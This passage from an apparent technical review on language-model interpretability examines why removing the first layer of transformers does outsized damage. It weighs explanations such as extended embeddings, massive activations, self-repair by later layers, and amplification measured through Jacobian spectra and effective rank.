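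Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. The case is clearest in Pythia, where the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel on the same input. The first MLP's input is therefore just the current token's embedding, so it always gives the same output for a given token. An engineer could replace this MLP with a second lookup table without changing the model's output.

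They add that removing the first layer leaves the rest of the network without access to the immediate context. That claim is too strong, because every later layer has its own attention and can still read earlier tokens. However, the later layers no longer receive input in the form they learned to use.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about which part of this early work matters most. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing one of the earliest layers left the models unable to write coherent text. Removing only the MLP of such a layer also caused complete failure, while removing only its attention did less harm. This fits an extended embedding better than it fits detokenization, which needs attention to bring neighbouring tokens together. But in another test, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama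 3, the attention of layer 0 was one of three parts whose removal reduced question answering to guessing.

### Early layers that write very large activations

Some early layers also do work that has little to do with the meaning of the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few numbers in the stream become enormous early in the network and stay nearly constant until the last few layers. A single layer produces them, layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a layer across model families and traces the jump to its normalisation and MLP weights acting together.

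*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that removed this write in LLaMA3 8B by deleting the contribution of layer 0's MLP at one token only, the marker that opens the text. This eliminated the massive activations and the attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The stream's vectors also stayed more varied, with an entropy of about 0.5 bits instead of 0.02. (Entropy is close to zero here when nearly all the vectors' length lies in one direction.) In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the large activations build up in several stages, and removing one stage undoes only part of the effect.

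A small change at one token could affect the whole text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere, and an attention sink is a token where it can do so harmlessly. Without a sink, heads in many later layers could start copying unwanted information from ordinary tokens. The first layer's contribution could therefore be essential at one token but look unremarkable when averaged over all tokens.

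Two findings count against this explanation for the spike. First, the layer that produces the large activations is not always layer 0. It is layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, so removing those layers should do the most damage if the activations caused the spike. But layer 0 is among the most damaging layers to remove in every transformer that Abbes and colleagues listed. Second, Shi and colleagues improved performance on several tasks without retraining by making the affected token's representation less rigid and weakening some attention sinks. Models therefore don't need these activations at full strength, although removing them completely could still do harm.

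Large activations may better explain isolated critical layers shortly after the first, such as layer 3 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the MLP is critical. To check this, an experimenter would have to find where the large activations begin in that model and measure the loss without them.

### Layers that mathematics depends on

The main experiment by Nepal and colleagues is about layers further in. They removed layers one at a time from four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested all eight versions on two sets of mathematics problems and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

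In mathematics, removing the most critical layers cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. These were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. They were largely the same in all four versions of each model, at every level of difficulty. On the factual questions, the drops were more even across layers, with a maximum of only 10% to 30%. (The paper states that it counts from zero only for a separate analysis, so the layer numbers may be one too high. Llama's layer 15 would then be layer 14, which is also on Abbes and colleagues' list of costliest layers.)

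Later training did not move the critical layers, but this is weaker evidence about why they became critical, because all four versions inherit much from the original training. The difference between Qwen and Llama is better evidence. Both are pre-norm transformers of about the same size, but their critical layers are in different places, so the general design cannot determine the positions.

Part of the contrast between mathematics and factual recall could come from the length of the answers. The mathematics prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, while many of the TriviaQA prompts asked for a direct answer. Suppose removing one layer causes an error in 1% of steps and removing another causes an error in 10%. On questions with one step, accuracy falls to 99% and 90%. On problems with 20 steps that must all be right, it falls to 82% and 12%. The same difference between layers would therefore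 look much larger in mathematics than in a factual test.

The sample answers that Nepal and colleagues print suggest that a small error rate per step is not the whole explanation. The question was how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen planned the solution correctly but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also followed a sensible plan but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Two answers prove little, but a small error rate per step would not usually produce several mistakes in such short calculations. The mistakes also suggest that the critical layers help with arithmetic rather than with reasoning in general. Comparing one-step sums with questions that require a long chain of recalled facts would separate the two possibilities.

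If the profile does change with the task, the number of later layers can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same for every task. The first-order formula can produce a different profile for each task, since both the contribution v_l and the downstream product P_l depend on the input. But these profiles differ only because different inputs make the layers compute different things, which is close to the third explanation.

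The similar profiles that Abbes and colleagues found across ten tasks don't contradict this, because the first layer's large share hides differences between tasks in the middle layers. The spike at the first layer seems to be common to all tasks, but some of the smaller peaks depend on the task.

### The argument from Mamba

Mamba models are also residual networks with many layers after the first, but their first layer accounts for only 19% of the total damage on average, compared with 62% in the transformers. Having residual connections and many later layers is therefore not enough to produce a strong spike.

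That conclusion is sound, but the comparison doesn't identify what else is needed. The smallest Mamba models have nearly the same first-layer share as the smallest Llama model, so the two families don't clearly differ at every size. A Mamba layer also does less than a transformer layer. Mamba-370m has 48 layers, while Pythia 410M, a transformer of similar size, has 24, so removing one layer takes out about half as much of the Mamba model. Removing the first two Mamba layers together would be a fairer comparison.

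Abbes and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's gates, which let every layer read the current token. But those gates read it from the residual stream, so both families still have a single entry point.

Their theorem for Mamba does not support the argument either. According to the theorem, each half of a deep network should account for about half of the damage. But the proof estimates the damage from removing a layer by a quantity that shrinks with the layer's distance from the output. If this quantity halved with each layer of distance, the second half of a 48-layer network would account for virtually all of the damage. The measured profiles don't show that pattern either, since removing layer 0 typically does some of the most damage in both 48-layer Mamba models.

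### A transformer that receives the embedding at every layer

Abbes and colleagues propose a transformer in which every layer receives the embedding, and they call it the strongest test of their theory. They say that if ranking its layers by the damage from removing them still gave the opposite order to ranking them by how much they change in fine-tuning, the embedding's single entry point would not be the property that matters. Their theorem doesn't quite support this, because it implies only that the two rankings no longer have to be opposed. The first layer's share of the total damage from removing layers would be a more direct measure.

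Nobody appears to have published the result, but suitable models exist. According to *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), Google's Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 feed information about each token into intermediate layers by combining a transformed copy of the ordinary embedding with a second lookup table. The EmbeddingGemma 2 model keeps only the transformed copy, which is very close to the proposed design. An experimenter could remove layers from these models, but would also need a matching model without the extra input for comparison.

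Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, trained two models that come closer to a controlled comparison. One is an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, and the other adds learned information about the current token at every layer. This information comes from separate tables rather than from the embedding, and each layer learns how much of it to use. Both models were trained on 200 billion tokens. The modification was meant to improve predictions for rare tokens, and the modified model had a lower loss than the ordinary one for both rare and common tokens.

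In the modified model of this pair, each layer adds its token information together with its MLP output, so bypassing the whole layer would remove both. To test the theory, an experimenter should remove the layer's attention and MLP contributions but keep its token information.

There is some reason to expect the spike to survive. Removing layer 0 from an ordinary transformer leaves layer 1 with the embedding as its input, and the model still fails. Layer 1 lacks whatever layer 0 computes from the embedding. The experiment would still be worth running, because a model trained with the extra input might learn to spread this computation over several layers.

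### Inferring the work from the damage

Explaining removal damage by the work that layers do can easily become circular, because researchers may use the same damage to identify that work. Lad and colleagues, for example, infer from the model's extreme sensitivity to removing the first layer that this layer extends the embedding. They also list "catastrophic sensitivity to deletion and swapping" as the observable sign of the detokenization stage.

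The other evidence for detokenization isn't circular, but it doesn't match the spike in damage at layer 0. Attention to nearby tokens is stronger throughout the early layers, and the attention head that joins the parts of words in Pythia 2.8B is in layer 2. If this work made layers irreplaceable, several early layers should each be very damaging to remove. But in most of the measured transformers, the damage falls steeply after layer 0. The proposed final stage has a similar problem. Lad and colleagues found the highest density of suppressing neurons in the final layers of all their models, but swapping the last two layers broke only the Pythia models.

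Nepal and colleagues also tested their mathematics layers without removing any. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors, then measured how much the groups at each layer still resembled those after the first layer. The resemblance fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, which include the critical layers. It hardly changed for a prompt of factual questions. The match gives the removal results some independent support, but it rests on one prompt per task, and Nepal and colleagues present it as exploratory. The fall also covers about six layers in each model, while the damage from removal is concentrated in one or two.

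Replacing layer 0 with a lookup table could test its proposed role more directly. For each token in the vocabulary, the table would hold the layer's average contribution over many texts. If the model then worked almost normally, the layer's essential role would be to extend each token's embedding without using context. If the model still failed, later layers would depend on something that layer 0 computes from the context.

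## Fourth explanation: later layers offset what was removed

Removing a layer also changes what the later layers add. According to this explanation, the removal does little harm if those changes make up for the missing contribution, even if that contribution was large and useful.

### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of removing a layer is the change in the output when v_l is missing from the final sum but every later layer still adds what it added in the intact network. The total effect, which is what removal experiments measure, also includes the later layers' responses to their new inputs.

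The earlier three-layer example shows how much the two can differ. In both versions, each layer adds 1, the output is 4 and the correct answer is 5. With the later layers held fixed, removing any one layer lowers the output to 3 and raises the loss by 3.

| Layer removed | Direct effect on the loss | Total effect if f_3(h) = h − 2 | Total effect if f_3(h) = 4 − h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 19.25 | 0 |
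| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Removing a layer has the same direct effect at every depth, so the uneven profiles come entirely from how the later layers respond. They increase the damage in one version and undo it in the other.

Most work on this subject measures logits, the scores that a language model turns into probabilities. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the removed component's direct effect. If a component adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. When later layers lower the logit further, they call it downstream breakage.

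### Counterweights, backups and normalisation

Suppose an early component adds x = 1 to the correct token's logit. If that component is removed, a later one can offset the loss in two different ways.

A counterweight is a later component that always offsets the early component's direct effect on the logit, x. If x is 1 and the counterweight adds −0.7x, the two together add 0.3 in the intact network and nothing once the early component is removed. The removal therefore lowers the logit by 0.3, although the direct effect was 1. The counterweight's derivative with respect to x is −0.7 with or without the early component, so the Jacobian of the intact network already includes the offset. If the counterweight added −1.2x instead, removing the early component would raise the logit by 0.2.

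A backup does nothing until the early component fails. Suppose it adds nothing while x is above 0.5, and 1.4 × (0.5 − x) below that. The logit is 1 in the intact network and 0.7 after the removal, so it again falls by 0.3. But the backup's derivative at x = 1 is zero, so the intact network's Jacobian does not capture its effect, and a linear estimate would predict a fall of 1.

| Early contribution x | Output with the counterweight | Output with the backup |
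|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Removing the layer completely lowers the output by 0.3 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a backup. Halving the layer's contribution does, because the output then falls by 0.15 with the counterweight and by 0.5 with the backup.

Normalisation can offset a removal without any later layer responding. If a removal shortens the stream, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream comes out larger. Let r be the old length divided by the new one. Rushing and Nanda show that

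change in logit = (r − 1) × (old logit) + r × (change in direct effect).

If the old logit is 15, the component supplied 0.5 of it and r is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. For small changes, a linear estimate also includes the effect of this rescaling.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its output on a different prompt, repeating this with 15 other prompts. They compared the direct and total effects of these replacements on the logit of the model's top token.

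For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since a removal should also disturb the layers that depend on the missing output. But when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the top token's logit than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many late MLPs, which lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the replacement.

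The two together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the responses were strongest. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight line relating it to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance, although it was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

An earlier team had seen backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, caused them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensates, so dropout isn't required. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component and so favor networks that can compensate, but they present this as conjecture.

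### Self-repair of single heads

Replacing a whole attention layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore replaced single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and used ordinary text, with a million tokens for many of the models. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the total effect. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

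Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. Because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, only the final normalisation follows these heads. Averaged over many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If other components restored a further 30% of the direct effect, for example, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair. They limited each measurement to between 0 and 100% before averaging and treat the result as a rough indication.

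The size of the normalisation effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. Replacing the output of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M with output from other text shortened the residual stream on 91% of the tested tokens, and replacing it with zero shortened the stream on all of them. Removing a layer also sets its output to zero, so normalisation may affect measured depth profiles more than it affects the results of most self-repair studies.

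Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to a small number of MLP neurons that had been opposing the head's effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the single most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The helpful neurons varied with the text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled.

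Rushing and Nanda consider the idea that later layers compensate because the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the error that remains in it. If one head fails to do its job, the error stays in the stream, and a later head can correct it. They found some support for this in heads that contributed less when their own output was fed back into their input. However, heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have substitutes, which counts against the idea.

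### Removal as a dose

The neurons that had been working against a head act as counterweights, and they need no special mechanism to respond when it is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that much apparent self-repair is of this kind. On their account, the intact model already contains the opposition, and removing a component merely releases it.

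Their main experiment used true and false versions of the same statement, which four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation by a measured amount. Let a be its activation on one statement, a' its activation on the partner statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to v is then a dose of

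λ = 2(m − v)/(a' − a).

The intact model is at λ = 1, the midpoint at λ = 0 and the partner's activation at λ = −1. Suppose a is 6 and a' is 2, so that m is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. Deletion therefore pushes the neuron past the midpoint, where the signal is erased, and well past the value it takes for the opposite answer. Deletion corresponds to a different λ for each pair of statements, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported.

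At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later neurons and parts of attention heads contributed to the correct verdict. They fitted a straight line to each one,

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the correct answer's lead by about 1.1 in the intact model and raised it by about 0.5 when the core took its partner's value. A component that always opposes the core should do exactly this, because opposing a wrong signal supports the right answer.

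Of the 81 slopes, 68 differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 components as following the linear law, but they tested only whether each slope differed from zero, not how well a line fit the data. At doses left out of the fit, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve predicted these points better, but it bent only slightly, whereas a backup that stays off until the core fails should produce a sharp bend.

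Components whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82. But the same alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it does not isolate the response to the core.

### The indirect-object task

The best-known case of self-repair occurs when GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, contribute more when the name movers are missing.

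Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three name movers. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. With the normalisation held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth on the measure used to find them, so rescaling is not its main cause.

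Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, having tested the same circuit by changing two of the name movers in steps. Seven of the ten known heads in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to head 7 of layer 10, which suppresses copying, and the next steepest was −0.127.

Five of those seven heads are backup name movers. Ahmad and colleagues call any head with a negative slope a counterweight, including one that already helps and helps more as the name movers weaken. Gong and colleagues' figures fit this description, since the backups jointly contribute 0.57 in the intact model and so are not dormant. They also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. The substantive disagreement is over whether slightly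 weakening the name movers already produces a small response, and the dose experiment indicates that it does for most of these heads.

Two of the remaining heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero and stayed flat even at doses far beyond the partner's value, so neither behaved like a backup switching on. The third head's response was curved, but it became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the copy-suppressing head. The curve therefore probably came from that head's influence.

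Gong and colleagues also prove that scores measured head by head in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head, though they don't prove that this happens in GPT-2. In practice, the best of these scores identified the backups only slightly better than chance (0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while comparing each head's effect before and after the removal reached 0.941. But the head-by-head scores leave out how each head responds to the name movers, so they could miss a counterweight just as easily as a dormant backup.

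Apart from this small circuit, the dose results come from one true-or-false task read at a single token, and from components chosen because their weights pointed to words about truth. The straight lines hold only between the two natural activations, and real deletions often fall outside that range. Replacing one of the two name movers with its average output fell outside it for 40% of the sentence pairs. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out backups that switch on only after a removal.

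They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because the percentages are shares of different things, and because deletion usually shortens the stream, whereas swapping in a partner's activation need not.

### Whole layers

Deleting a layer removes far more than deleting a neuron or a head does. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closest to a dose experiment on whole layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They found that each layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and grew during training. They then multiplied one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B by values from 0 to 2 and measured the direction of the next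 layer's contribution.

The next layer's opposition to the first contribution grew almost linearly with the size of that contribution. When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution completely, the next layer's output pointed in the contribution's direction instead, most strongly in the earlier layers. A backup switching on could explain this reversal, but a fixed linear response can also produce it. Suppose the next layer adds 0.2 − 0.7x in that direction, where x is the size of the first contribution. It adds −0.5 when x is 1 and +0.2 when x is 0, although the derivative is always −0.7. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

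They found no such opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2, the model family in which self-repair is best documented. This is only weak evidence against self-repair, because an average over whole contributions can easily hide a few heads that oppose each other in one direction.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that, in an image model combining Mamba and attention, compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. Its controls disturbed the stream by the same amount as removing a block, but in ways unrelated to the block's computation. Gong and colleagues found the same for attention heads. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer identified the backup name movers.

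### Removals that lower the loss

Removing a component that works against the correct answer can improve the prediction. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that McDougall's team showed that the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. On the indirect-object task, that token is usually the correct name, so the head makes the answer worse. A single neuron can also work against the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing one neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement increased the correct verdict's lead by about 2.9.

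Training can still favour such a component, because overconfident predictions increase the loss. Suppose repeating an earlier word is right 80% of the time. The model gives the repeated word a probability of 0.80 with a suppressing head and 0.95 without the head.

| Case | Loss with the head | Loss without it | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repeated word is right (80%) | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
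| The repeated word is wrong (20%) | 1.61 | 3.00 | +1.39 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.14 |

On a test containing only sentences where repetition is right, removing the head would improve the model's performance, even though the model does worse on ordinary text without it. An improvement on one task is therefore weak evidence that the removed component is useless or harmful in general.

Normalisation can also make a removal look helpful. If the correct token's old logit is 15, the component's direct effect on it is 0.2 and r is 1.02, removing the component raises that logit by about 0.1. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on tokens where the head had been helping. The rescaling enlarges the other tokens' logits too, so it mostly makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss only where the model was already right.

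### Compensation and depth

Many later layers could offset the removal of an early layer, but only the final normalisation can offset the removal of the last one. If every later layer offset the same small fraction of a missing contribution, removing early layers would do the least harm and removing the last layer the most. Uniform compensation therefore makes the spike at the first layer harder to explain.

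Compensation could produce a spike only if it worked for most layers and failed for the first. Some evidence points that way. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables of data, skipping one layer at a time and reading out a prediction after each later layer. Predictions got worse and then recovered when the skipped layer was in the middle or later, but mostly did not recover when it was early, except in one small model. McGrath and colleagues found that replacing the output of early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Those layers mattered because later layers used their output, so losing them disrupted the later layers, which did not compensate.

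Compensation could widen the gap between the first layer and the rest, but it probably could not create it. As a rough calculation, suppose that removing any one of 36 layers would do equal damage without compensation, and that the network offsets 70% of the loss for every layer except the first. The first layer's share of the total damage then rises from 2.8% to 8.7%, or to 24% if damage grows with the square of what remains missing. To reach the 60% share measured in Qwen3-8B, the network would have to offset about 98% of the loss for the other layers in the linear case and 86% in the squared case. In the Chinchilla model, 70% was the figure for the best-compensated layers.

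The calculation also leaves out the last layer, whose removal no later layer can offset. If its contribution were as useful as the others, removing it should do about as much damage as removing the first. Abbes and colleagues list the layers whose removal does the most damage, and the last layer appears for only two of the five transformers.

None of these studies measures compensation for whole layers against depth in the units of the depth profile. McGrath and colleagues come closest, but they treated attention and MLPs separately, used factual prompts and measured the top token's logit. Rushing and Nanda plot self-repair by layer for single heads only. An experiment to fill this gap would measure the loss after removing each layer, once with the later layers' contributions held at their original values and once with those contributions recomputed. The first measurement takes little compute,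 because a single intact run provides every v_l, and the experimenter only has to subtract each one from the final stream. If the middle layers have large direct effects and small total effects, the later layers are compensating for their removal. If both effects are small, the middle layers add little that the output needs, so there is little to compensate for.

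## Do trained networks amplify or damp a removed contribution?

For small changes, the downstream product P_l captures the later layers' whole response to a removal, including any steady opposition from counterweights. Several teams have measured such products, or the Jacobians that go into them, in trained networks. They found that later layers strongly amplify changes in a few directions and affect changes in most others much less. How later layers change a removed contribution therefore depends mainly on its direction.

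### Singular values and effective rank

In two dimensions, a matrix turns the circle of all changes of length 1 into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the matrix's singular values. A matrix that acts on a stream of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 singular values. The largest is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any change.

Each singular value σ_i has an input direction w_i and an output direction u_i. A change along w_i comes out along u_i, σ_i times as long. Splitting the downstream product in this way turns the first-order estimate into a sum:

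removal cost of layer l ≈ −[σ_1 (w_1 · v_l)(g · u_1) + σ_2 (w_2 · v_l)(g · u_2) + ...].

A direction adds much to the increase in loss from removing layer l only if the later layers don't shrink it, the layer's contribution v_l points partly along it, and the loss is sensitive to the output direction it maps to. For example, if the later layers multiply the first number in the stream by 10 and the second by 0.5, they amplify a change in the first number tenfold and halve a change in the second.

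| Contribution v | Direction that lowers the loss (−g) | Length at the output | Estimated removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The spectral norm is 10 in every row, but the estimated cost ranges from 0 to 10.

In a large stream, a random direction is almost never close to the one that is stretched most. Suppose one of 4,096 singular values is 10 and the rest are 0.5. The mean of their squares is 0.27, so a random change typically shrinks to about 0.52 of its length, the square root of that mean. A contribution whose cosine with the stretched direction is 0.1 grows by 12%, and one with a cosine of 0.5 grows fivefold.

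Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over directions. It equals exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is each squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squares. If seven singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 7. It is 2.3 both for the values 3, 1, 1 and 1 and for 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A low effective rank therefore means that a few directions dominate, but not that the matrix amplifies anything.

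### Aligned directions in image classifiers

The pattern first became clear in image classifiers. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) measured the Jacobians of residual networks, many with 16 blocks, on their training images. The directions stretched most were nearly the same across blocks. The largest singular value of the i-th block was about 1/i, counting from the block where the pattern began.

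A change along a shared direction then grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/i at block i. If all 16 blocks followed this rule, a change made after the first block would grow 8.5-fold by the output, and one made after the eighth would grow 1.9-fold. The square-root model, in which layers respond in unrelated directions, gives growth factors of 4 and 1.4 for the same changes. Alignment therefore increases the effect of early changes, but only those in the shared directions.

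There are few of these shared directions. In the fully connected networks, each Jacobian had at most as many sizeable singular values as the task had classes. The skip connection carries changes in all other directions forward almost unaltered, so being early in the network does little to amplify a block's contribution if the block mostly writes outside the shared directions.

Li and Papyan found no alignment before training or in trained networks without skip connections. They also observed that growth became exponential at inputs on the boundary between two classes, so the same later blocks can amplify a change by different amounts on different images. Li and Papyan did not test transformers.

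### Three language models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the exact Jacobian of every layer, skip connection included, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2. For each layer, they then multiplied the Jacobians from that layer to the output. In Llama, the effective rank of this product was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole network. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers.

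These products start at a layer's input, so they include that layer's own Jacobian. The layer's contribution is added to the stream after that Jacobian acts, so the change from removing it passes only through the layers that follow. The 6.7 therefore applies to changes to the embedding, while the effect of removing layer 0 depends on the product that starts at layer 1.

Effective rank can't establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the output. If a network stretched five directions 200-fold and passed the other 4,091 through unchanged, its effective rank would be 6.3. Contributions in those 4,091 directions would still reach the output at full length, and the loss could still depend on them.

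The calculation for Llama also kept only the 512 largest singular values, so no effective rank could exceed 512, and the true value for the last layer may be much higher than 436. Gemma's stream is narrower, and its calculation used all the singular values, so the cut-off can't have caused the concentration there.

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from its training, including the random starting weights, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the design from that of training. Before training, the product of all 32 layers had an effective rank of about 326. After training it was about 42. (The paper calls this a fall of two orders of magnitude, but it is roughly eightfold. Both products are subject to the limit of 512, which probably hides part of the fall.)

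Before training, every layer except layer 0 changed the stream very little. Their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it doesn't turn, clustered near 1. A residual design with many later layers therefore doesn't amplify early contributions by itself, and the amplification has to come from training. Layer 0 differed from the others even before training, perhaps because the embedding was small compared with what that layer added to it.

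In trained Llama, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues in layers 5 to 19 had a magnitude above 1, so those layers shrink changes along most of the directions the eigenvalues describe. About 98% of the eigenvalues in all three models were complex, so the layers rotate changes as well as scale them. A random matrix of Llama's size also has almost 99% complex eigenvalues (all but about 51), so the high share is weak evidence of anything learned, though Fernando and Guitchounts treat it as a sign of rotation in the computation.

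### Growth that eigenvalues don't reveal

For a normal matrix, the singular values are the sizes of the eigenvalues. For a non-normal one, the largest singular value can be much larger than the size of any eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, yet it turns (0, 1) into (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long. Applying the matrix again gives (4, 0.25), and then (3, 0.125). A change that grows this way eventually dies away, but a network has a limited number of layers and may end while the change is still large.

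The 4 in the corner is the non-normal part, and replacing it with zero leaves a matrix that halves every vector. The Schur decomposition rotates the coordinates to put any matrix into this form, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. Fernando and Guitchounts used it to remove or double the non-normal part of every layer's average Jacobian without changing the eigenvalues, then multiplied the altered Jacobians together again.

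| Model | Effective rank without the non-normal part | As trained | With the part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

(For trained OLMo, this calculation gives 55.5 where the earlier one gave 42, so the figures are approximate.)

As Fernando and Guitchounts scaled the non-normal part up from zero, the size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude. This growth is better evidence of amplification than the effective rank, which reflects only how the stretching is distributed, not how large it is. The arrangement of the non-normal part also matters. When they replaced that part with random numbers of the same total size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo.

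They write that removing the non-normal part largely dissolves the concentration. That describes OLMo well, since its effective rank is then 314, close to the untrained model's 326. In Llama and Gemma, the eigenvalues alone give effective ranks of only about 45 and 39, so they also account for much of the concentration.

The experiment is also limited because it used Jacobians averaged over 1,000 texts. If a layer multiplied a change by 0.5 on half the texts and by −0.5 on the other half, its average effect would be zero, even though it halved the size of the change on every text. Removing a layer changes the loss on individual texts, so estimating how much removal increases the loss requires the Jacobians for each text.

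### A context of one token

The most serious limitation is that the analysis leaves out attention to other tokens. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's stream vector through each layer on its own, as if it were the only token in the text. The Jacobians are exact for that calculation, but the model performs a different one when it processes a passage.

With a single token, the token's attention weight on itself is always 1, whatever its vector contains. In a real passage, that weight might be 0.1, with the other 0.9 on earlier tokens. The single-token calculation then makes the route from the token to itself ten times too strong. It also leaves out how a change in the token can alter how much it attends to each earlier token, and how changes in the earlier tokens can reach it through attention.

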